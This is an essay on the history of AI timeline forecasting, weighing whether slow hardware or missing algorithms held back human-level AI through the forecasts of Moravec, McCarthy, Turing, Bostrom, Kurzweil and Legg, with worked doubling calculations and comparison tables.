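# Brain-scale hardware or better algorithms: which has held back human-level AI

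## The two claims and how they could be tested

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what has held it back. One camp has held that computers were too slow, and that human-level AI would follow soon after machines matched the processing speed of the human brain. The other has held that nobody had found the right algorithms, the step-by-step methods a program uses to get from its input to its answer. The disagreement matters to forecasters because computer speed has grown steadily enough to project years ahead, while nobody has a comparable way to project the discovery of new algorithms. If speed was the obstacle, forecasters can use its growth to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

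Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his former adviser John McCarthy disagreed about whether AI needed faster computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient, while his own work on robot vision had persuaded him that they were hopelessly slow. Moravec had argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. McCarthy still disagreed in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

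### Measures

Until about 2000, most forecasters measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Later writers use FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a form like scientific notation. The two units do not convert exactly, but Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, used a rule of thumb that equates 100 million MIPS with about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is close enough for this debate, in which people argue over orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

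Brain-scale hardware is a machine whose speed equals some estimate of the operations the human brain performs each second. The estimates vary widely because nobody knows which events in nerve tissue do the computing. One method counts every signal that passes between neurons. Another starts with a piece of tissue whose job a program can already do, then scales up the program's computing needs to the whole brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. The estimates Grace collected go up to 10^25, for a simulation that includes the chemistry inside the cells.

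All of these numbers refer to running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs in order to work. Training compute is the total number of operations needed for the system to learn. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle label a hundred thousand pictures a second, but would need nearly three hours for the training. Moravec recognized this difference in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results. A computer may therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system but much too slow to train one, so a forecaster who speaks of "enough hardware" has to specify whether it is enough for running or for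 training.

### Strong and moderate forms

Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, reviewed the published forecasts she could find and found that about half relied on extrapolating hardware trends. A typical forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, extends the trend in hardware prices to find the year when that much computation becomes fairly cheap, and adds a guess at how long the software will take, called the software lag. This method depends on a hardware-sufficiency assumption, which is that human-level AI will follow soon after brain-scale hardware becomes available or cheap.

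In the strong form of the hardware claim, human-level AI follows sufficient hardware almost immediately. Grace describes the possibility that the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, so that the first people to try something brain-like on enough hardware will get a result about as good as a brain. Forecasts usually assume something milder. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute to Moravec and others the premise that the software would probably come within two decades of cheap human-level processing power. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec argued that "under current circumstances" computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He expected engineers to succeed because evolution had produced natural intelligence through a limited number of survival experiments, which he estimated at no more than about 10^18, and engineering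 had already covered much of the same ground.

The strong form of the algorithm claim is that the speed of the machine is nearly irrelevant. McCarthy argued that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. He added that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, and that nobody could therefore predict the date of human-level AI. Grace describes a related view, that the brain contains algorithmic secrets that only unimaginably large amounts of hardware could replace. Together, the two views imply that the right idea would let even an old machine reach human level, which no affordable machine could do without it.

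*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) presents a more moderate version. Sandberg wrote that better hardware had brought some amazing improvements in areas such as chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often seemed to give the bigger jumps. He suspected that more money and staff would not speed up software progress much, because algorithmic inventions are rare and researchers cannot design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. For that reason, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

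A third possible constraint is a shortage of information for programs to learn from, which both camps have at times treated as part of their own position. AI Impacts, in *Research topic: Hardware, software and AI*, lists bigger and better training sets beside hardware and software as a source of progress. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, observed that many AI researchers had chosen problems they took to be "knowledge-limited", where the difficulty lay in how much a program knew. This differs from a shortage of algorithms, because even a perfect learning method needs something to learn from. Bostrom thought this was the easy requirement to meet, because cameras, microphones and touch sensors would supply a steady flow of information about the world.

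### When an input binds

Both sides accept that human-level AI needs hardware, algorithms and something to learn from. All three can be necessary while only one is the bottleneck, or binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would bring human-level AI soonest if the others stayed the same. The bottleneck can change from one decade to the next.

Hanson asked Moravec why, if the speed of researchers' computers sets the pace, we shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a 100 MIPS workstation costs the same, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, ordinary workstations become powerful enough in year 20. Dismissing half of the researchers and doubling the computing power of each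 one who remains brings the date forward to year 19. Dismissing seven-eighths brings it to year 17, and keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, brings it to year 14.

Those dates all hold only if the remaining researchers make every discovery the original thousand would have made. Moravec did not believe that ten people could. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. So at some point as the number of researchers falls from a thousand to ten, ideas replace machines as the scarce input, although AI requires the same hardware throughout. Hanson replied that the model still lacked the function needed to locate this change, one that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any machine speed.

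### Two curves that cross

In an imagined debate with Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) describes human-level AI as arriving when two curves cross, a picture both camps can accept. The first curve is the compute available to developers, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The second is the compute that human-level AI would require, which falls as people learn more. Yudkowsky is sceptical about using this picture to forecast, because forecasters can plot only the first curve.

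Let *G* be the factor by which the requirement exceeds the supply, *h* the years that available compute takes to double, and *a* the years that the requirement takes to halve. The wait is then

*T* = log₂ *G* ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*a*).

A millionfold gap between the computing power available and the amount required is about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. In the version of Moore's law that Bostrom used, processor speed doubles every 18 months, so hardware alone would close the gap in 30 years. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every 18 months, the gap would close in 15 years. A single insight that cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000 would remove about 10 of the 20 doublings. Hardware alone would then close the remaining gap in 15 years, and both trends together would close it in seven and a half.

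Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, due to better methods. Effective compute is a developer's compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a reference year. If both trends run for three years, machines become four times as fast and the same performance takes a quarter of the compute, so effective compute grows sixteenfold.

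The doublings also explain why forecasters who trusted the hardware trend could tolerate poor estimates of the brain's computing power. A thousandfold error moves the date by only 15 years. Disagreement about price moves it by the same amount. Moravec's forecast was for a brain-scale computer costing about $1,000, whereas Grace thought someone would build human-level AI "in a flash" if it cost $1 million.

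The camps disagree about the shape of the second curve. On the strong hardware claim, it is nearly flat and lies close to the speed of the brain, so the date depends on the first curve. On McCarthy's view, it stays out of reach until someone has the right ideas, then drops far below what machines can already do. The state before such a drop is called a hardware overhang, in which machines are fast enough for some ability but nobody knows the method that would produce it. Sandberg argued that if ideas come last, the owners of the first human-level system will have computing power to spare and can immediately run many copies of it, or much faster ones, whereas if hardware comes last, the first system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford.

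How well the date of brain-scale hardware can guide a forecast depends on how easily hardware and better algorithms can replace each other. Grace gave an example from the board game Go, where programmers measure playing strength by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A strong program, MoGo, running 64 simulations reached the same rating as a weak one, FatMan, running 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computation. If it takes a lot of ingenuity to save a little hardware, most workable designs will need roughly as much hardware as a brain, and the forecasters' method is sound. But if a little ingenuity saves a lot of hardware, the first human-level system might need far more or far less than that. In 2015, Grace knew of no strong evidence either way.

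### Rival predictions

The claims lead to different expectations about the years around the arrival of brain-scale hardware.

- If hardware binds, human-level AI follows after a short lag, and the lag is steady: forecasters do not have to keep lengthening it as the years pass. Giving an existing method a faster machine produces large gains.
- If algorithms bind, the lag has nothing to do with that date. It may last for decades, or human-level AI may come first. Progress arrives in jumps after discoveries, and the new methods would have worked on older machines.
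- If data binds, progress tracks the supply of examples and experience. Faster machines and better methods disappoint until someone collects or generates more to learn from.

People who hold the moderate forms of these claims expect both hardware and algorithms to matter. Grace considered the arrival of brain-scale hardware only a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI. If machines passed that level and human-level AI did not arrive, she wrote, one could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important and start to rule out similar views. But it is hard to know when machines have passed that level, because estimates of it range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At the pace she assumed, with the price of computing falling tenfold every four years, crossing that range takes 16 years, and anyone whose forecast has failed at one estimate can move to a higher one.

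Experiments that vary one input at a time avoid this problem. AI Impacts proposed using a modern understanding of AI to write a program for 1980s computers, then comparing it with what researchers achieved on those machines at the time. The reverse experiment would run the ideas of the 1970s or 1980s on modern machines. AI Impacts guessed, very roughly, that either experiment would take 2,000 hours of work. An easier method is to search existing records for cases where the same program ran on a somewhat faster machine, or a better program ran on the same machine. Such small comparisons may mislead about large changes, because programmers design software for the machines they have. The two inputs also may not be independent. If faster machines also help people find better methods, performance will rise in step with hardware even where the methods account for most of the improvement.

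## 1950 to 1987: was the early machine too slow or badly programmed?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that a computer would need to store about 10^9 bits to pass for a person in conversation. In his test, the imitation game, an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, with such a machine, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

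Estimates of the brain's own storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the low end, and he suspected that most of it held visual impressions and that higher kinds of thinking used very little. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. The Manchester computer he was programming held about 165,000 bits, some 6,000 times too few, but he thought engineers could already build a store of 10^7 bits.

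In 1950, Alan Turing did not think computers had to get any faster. Their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he counted as a margin of safety. But he was comparing single parts with single cells, and a brain has tens of billions of cells working at once, whereas the computers of the time carried out instructions one after another.

Turing considered programming the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. They would write about 10^9 digits by hand, enough to fill the machine's whole store.

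Turing wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build a child machine, try to teach it, alter it and try again. This process resembles evolution but should be faster, because the experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and choose a change that might fix it. Because each reward or punishment conveys so little information, the teacher would also have to give instructions in some language. Turing taught a simple child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

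Turing's child-machine proposal replaces most of the programming with teaching, which he assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. Under this plan, a thinking machine would also need experience. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, went back to entering knowledge by hand. More than half a century after Turing's paper, McCarthy still expected the child machine to work eventually, but programs could not yet learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, or understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

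### The case for better ideas

Five years after Turing's paper, four researchers proposed the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one part of the problem in two months.

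McCarthy was still optimistic in 1963, when he founded the Stanford AI project. Its goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to Moravec, whose account appears in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

McCarthy (1973) wrote the memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* with ARPA in mind, the US defence agency that funded much of the field. He called progress in the theory disappointingly slow, though no worse than in genetics before the DNA breakthrough. He mainly blamed "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas", which had kept theorists from working on the right problems. He wanted them to work out what a program has to know about the world before asking how it should search for answers. None of his six points concerned computer speed.

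### Moravec's essay and McCarthy's reply

Moravec, then a student in McCarthy's laboratory, thought slow computers were holding the field back. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he compared human vision with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. The PDP-10 would need 160 seconds to subtract the local average from every point of a million-point picture. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 such operations a second, by passing ten images a second through about a thousand layers of processing. That made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure tenfold because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He separately calculated, from how often nerve cells can change state, that the whole brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10.

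He did not think intelligence was especially hard to build, since it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. He compared building it to building aeroplanes. Inventors with weak engines found flight very difficult, but "with enough power anything will fly", and designers can then improve the aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes. He argued that AI researchers were trying to perfect the design first. Their computers could not run inefficient methods, so they spent their time looking for efficient ones, sometimes without any evidence that these existed.

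Moravec also thought his colleagues rarely complained about their machines partly out of wishful thinking and partly out of fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also accused influential researchers of snobbery, because they wanted to discover laws of intelligence like theoretical physicists and looked down on engineering.

Within three weeks, McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the computers of the day, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would achieve this even with a billion times the power. But he conceded that hardware might be the bottleneck, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted.

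He rejected Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, calling it "simply false". He said it could be tested, because a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer, only later. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, and less than nine hours on the newer KL-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to show it.

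The argument works well against the claim that the methods already existed, but less well against the claim that faster computers would help people find them. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could process about 200 pictures a year, far too few to compare rival schemes by experiment. Such experiments were much of the reason Moravec wanted more computing power.

McCarthy and Moravec also had different problems in mind. McCarthy's memorandum had described vision as mostly separable from the main problem of AI. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) wrote that the belief that hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

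In his 1976 essay, Moravec also forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. By his own later figures, a mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and provided 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about 100 MIPS, roughly a ten-thousandth of what he had predicted.

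### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1998 Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computer power, without faulting researchers' ideas. He wrote that general computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The first figure agrees with the growth rates he gives elsewhere, since doubling every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that comes to almost 17 doublings. He based the second on a survey of the computers that AI researchers had used. The table combines that account with the prices that *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives for each period.

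| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Late 1970s | KL-10 (Stanford) | A gift from the maker | 1.5 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
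| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec's two accounts describe the same trend but disagree slightly about the early years. *Power and Presence* has AI researchers using $10 million supercomputers as late as the mid-1960s. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had frightened the US government into supporting AI, but military research money shrank at the end of the Vietnam war. Funding recovered a little in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were sharing it. As computing got cheaper, laboratories bought more and cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Moravec attributed this mainly to necessity, but partly to habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. If he was right, that opinion contributed to AI's shortage of computing power.

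The line was not quite as flat as Moravec drew it. In his 1976 essay, he calculated that time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, left each PDP-10 user with about a tenth of its power. A Sun-3 gave one researcher the whole MIPS, so individuals gained about tenfold, which is still small compared with a factor of 100,000. Memory had also lagged. The PDP-10 in the essay held 9.4 million bits, not counting disks. Turing had thought a store of that size feasible in 1950 and expected a thinking machine to need a hundred times as much.

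Moravec's history does not settle whether hardware or programming held AI back. If AI programs had the same 1 MIPS for thirty years, then those years tested how far better ideas could go alone, and he judged that research had "marked time". Computers that were far too slow would explain that result. But McCarthy, who also thought progress had been slow, would have expected the same result if people were working on the wrong problems. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at programs that had more computing power than the rest.

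### Programs with more power

Moravec named chess, seismic exploration for oil, and intelligence gathering as three fields that had kept access to the largest computers. Chess programs improved steadily, which supports his argument, although the game's prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as computers. Chess is also unusually well suited to fast machines, because a program can play better just by looking further ahead. McCarthy objected that nobody had an equivalent method for most of AI.

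The other two exceptions, oil companies and spy agencies, are hard to use as evidence. In his article Moravec described their work as "closely held secrets", and in *Power and Presence* he wrote only that such exceptions "probably exist". The companies and agencies may have had much better programs, but he gave no results to compare with those of ordinary laboratories.

In the late 1950s, AI researchers had also used some of the world's largest computers, but their first reasoning and translation programs still disappointed people. This is weak evidence against Moravec, since even those computers ran at less than 1 MIPS. But results also depended heavily on the program and the problem. In 1958 the same model of computer, the IBM 704, ran both a chess program that played very badly and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how to score positions and beat a Connecticut champion.

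Speech recognition is a better test because its planners wrote down in advance how much computing they expected to need. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed that within five years a program should understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors of meaning. They assumed a 100-MIPS computer, about a hundred times faster than a PDP-10, and allowed processing to take a few times as long as the speech. The Harpy system at Carnegie Mellon met the target in 1976. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy made 5% errors of meaning and used about a tenth of the computing the planners had allowed. A 1-MIPS machine would need about half a minute to do that much computing for each second of speech.

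The saving came from better searching. An earlier program, Hearsay-I, pursued its most promising guess first and got 69% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. Dragon, which followed in 1974, examined every path through a network of permitted sentences. It got 51% wrong and ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. Harpy used the same kind of network but at each step kept only the paths close to the best one. Its contemporary Hearsay-II took two to twenty times as long as Harpy and made 16% errors of meaning with the same grammar. On this task, then, a better search method helped at least as much as a computer ten times faster would have.

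Reddy blamed the field's slow progress on the number of choices designers faced. He counted 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which he estimated gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Researchers could judge a choice only by building it into a complete system. Faster computers would have made each trial quicker, so Moravec could call this a hardware problem too. Reddy also believed that Hearsay-I's design would have met the 1971 target if his team had known as much about speech sounds then as it did by the end, which would mean that the program had mostly lacked knowledge.

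Harpy's task was narrow, however: it handled requests to a document-retrieval system, in sentences that fitted a fixed grammar. In 1992 Reddy's group demonstrated Sphinx II, which handled arbitrary English speakers and several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits, about the speed the planners of 1971 had assumed. It also relied on Markov tables, which store the probabilities that one sound follows another. Dragon had introduced Markov models to connected-speech recognition 18 years earlier, but its successors at Carnegie Mellon had dropped them. Moravec counted Sphinx II among the successes of faster computers, and it fits his theory that an old idea did well on a new machine. But Sphinx II had learned its tables from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, and a 100-MIPS computer in 1974 would have needed those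 recordings as well.

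## 1988 to 2005: forecasts dated by brain-equivalent hardware

After his 1976 forecast, Moravec repeatedly lowered the budget he assumed for human-level AI and postponed the date. He recalled in 2004 that his first estimate of the brain's speed, made in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that speed in ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s he hoped only for an effort like those of the weapons laboratories, which he thought would produce a fast enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec wrote that his book *Mind Children* (1988) had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years.

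The forecast date had moved from about 1984 to about 2028, mostly because the later forecast required a much lower hardware price. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold over the same period, which adds a little over three doublings of computing power per dollar. Lowering the price from, say, $3 billion to $10,000 adds another 18 doublings. If each doubling takes two years, the higher estimate delays the forecast by about seven years and the lower price delays it by 36.

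### The retina calculation

Moravec based his later estimates on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its function fairly well, and robotics researchers had written vision programs that did similar work. The 1998 version of his calculation has three steps.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
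2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared a billion operations a second, the rate for one small piece of tissue, to the full power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers.

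The third step is the least secure, because it treats the retina as typical of the whole brain. In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations per second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal neurons. By the 1998 article's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS instead of 100 million.

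In the published commentary on Moravec's article, Anders Sandberg wrote that the estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, although his own neuron counts imply that it was too large. He also made his own estimate from the columns of about 100 cells that make up the cortex. He assumed 10^8 columns, each connected to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain needs 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

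Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because two small neurons can evolve as easily as one large one, with the same material and energy. He also thought that counting signals was a poor way to measure computation, since what matters is the result. He admitted that the retina was unusual. Its need to be thin and transparent might have led it to evolve more computation than other tissue, or might have prevented a better design from evolving. He could not say which, so his estimate might be too high or too low. To support it, he cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion with about a thirtieth of the computing power he had estimated for the brain.

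Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS also assumes that programmers will know how to reproduce the brain's functions efficiently. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. His figure was for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom pointed out that engineers might not learn how to write such programs until they had already built a whole artificial brain. In that case the first human-level system would have to simulate its neurons one by one, which he estimated would take about 10^17 operations per second.

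### What *Mind Children* predicted

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who cites *Mind Children* to predict strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky uses the failed date as his first example of why people should not base forecasts on the brain's computing power. Several readers objected that Moravec had never made that prediction.

The 2010 date in *Mind Children* is for hardware. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. He later remembered the second price as $10,000. He titled the section "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which would mean 2028. The book opens with the prediction, quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1988, that "robots with human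 intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The description on the book's LibraryThing page also gives forty years for machines that match people.

Moravec therefore expected human-level AI between about 2028 and 2038. Yudkowsky attributed to him a date that Moravec had given only for a supercomputer. The book is less clear about whether 2028 is when a personal computer becomes powerful enough or when someone has a program that makes it intelligent. Readers who checked the book disagreed about this too.

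Yudkowsky's version is still a reasonable question for Moravec. If a lack of computing power is what prevents human-level AI, the first powerful enough computer should be able to run the first human-level program. Moravec expected that computer before 2010, so he needed some other reason for the twenty-year delay after that.

### Why the machine had to be cheap

Moravec's reason was that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, for example when their computers cost about $1,000. In 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough a decade later. But he saw no point in using a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model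 humans are available". The owners of such machines needed them for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could run.

Cutting the price of brain-scale computing from $20 million to $1,000 requires a 20,000-fold increase in computing power per dollar, or a little over 14 doublings. According to Moravec, this measure doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. If supercomputers reached brain scale in 2008, a $1,000 computer would do so in about 2037, 2029 or 2022 at these respective rates. His prediction that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 therefore required one of the two faster rates.

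One commentator, David Villa, saw no reason to wait. He thought that proving human-level AI possible would justify the cost of a supercomputer, just as research in particle physics justified expensive equipment. If a $20 million machine could nearly reach human level, one costing $30 or $40 million might exceed it and could help design cheaper ones. Moravec answered that the project would need at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people with money thought AI was useful or likely to work. He preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

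Moravec had also been disappointed by special hardware. In 1992 he tried to move a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried about six approaches, but the processors spent so long communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his 20-MIPS desktop workstation.

In the same exchange, Moravec said he had a strategy for four decades of robot development that would roughly follow 400 million years of vertebrate evolution. He expected robots with the perception and movement of a lizard by 2010. A growing robot industry would then pay for further improvements, since each small step would make a better product. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) gave 2040 as the date for human-level machines. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected robots with computers capable of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human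 intelligence by 2050.

Within about two years, Moravec gave dates of 2020, 2040 and 2050, all based on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. The dates may differ partly because he was predicting different things, from a first success in a laboratory to robots that rival people generally. But the hardware calculation did not determine which date he chose.

### Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

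In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but did not estimate the brain's computing power himself. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it, and another thought they might be ten orders of magnitude short.

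Vinge expected developing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". He concluded that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how much more powerful, but if hardware doubles in power every 18 months, it takes five years to go from matching the brain to being ten times as powerful. His dates leave little room for such a delay. If the workshop's majority was right, hardware might not match the brain until 2032, two years after the end of his range.

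Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and roughly 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure was Moravec's estimate, based on the retina. For the upper one, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. AI researchers might then have to wait up to ten more years to get machines of that power.

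Bostrom proposed basing the software on the principles of the brain, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough of them in about fifteen years, by 2012. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. Backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He expected the right initial structure for the network to be harder to find, but he cited evidence that much of the cortex starts out general-purpose. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

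Bostrom described this as the argument for superhuman AI in the first third of the century, but added in 2008 that he thought the probability of it arriving by 2033 was less than 50%. His latest date for the hardware was 2024, and adding ten years for access gives 2034. The argument therefore allows for his slowest hardware estimate but leaves no similar margin for the software.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2020 and machines to pass Turing's test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the brain estimate to 10^16 and kept the 2029 date. He allowed roughly a decade between cheap hardware and passing the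 test because he expected scientists to need until the 2020s to work out the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar forecast but thought hardware mattered less. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, published at the end of 2009, he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". Faster computers would still help researchers look for those algorithms and make less efficient ones usable. His most likely date for roughly human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

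Legg thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He considered the cortex the hard part, and guessed that machine-learning methods could do its job within ten years. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg has since stayed close to the same date. The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that by "minimal AGI" he meant an agent able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do.

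| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Hardware arrives | Price or machine assumed | Software lag | Date of AI | Reason for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | Before 2010; by 2030 | $10 million; $1,000 | Up to about ten years after cheap hardware | About 2028 to 2038 | Hardware has to become cheap |
| Vinge (1993) | None of his own | About 2002 to 2032, from the workshop majority | None | Until hardware is well beyond the brain | 2005 to 2030, superhuman | False starts and experiments |
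| Bostrom (1998) | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 | Best supercomputers | Up to ten years for access; software by about 2012 | By about 2033, superhuman | Funding; neuroscience |
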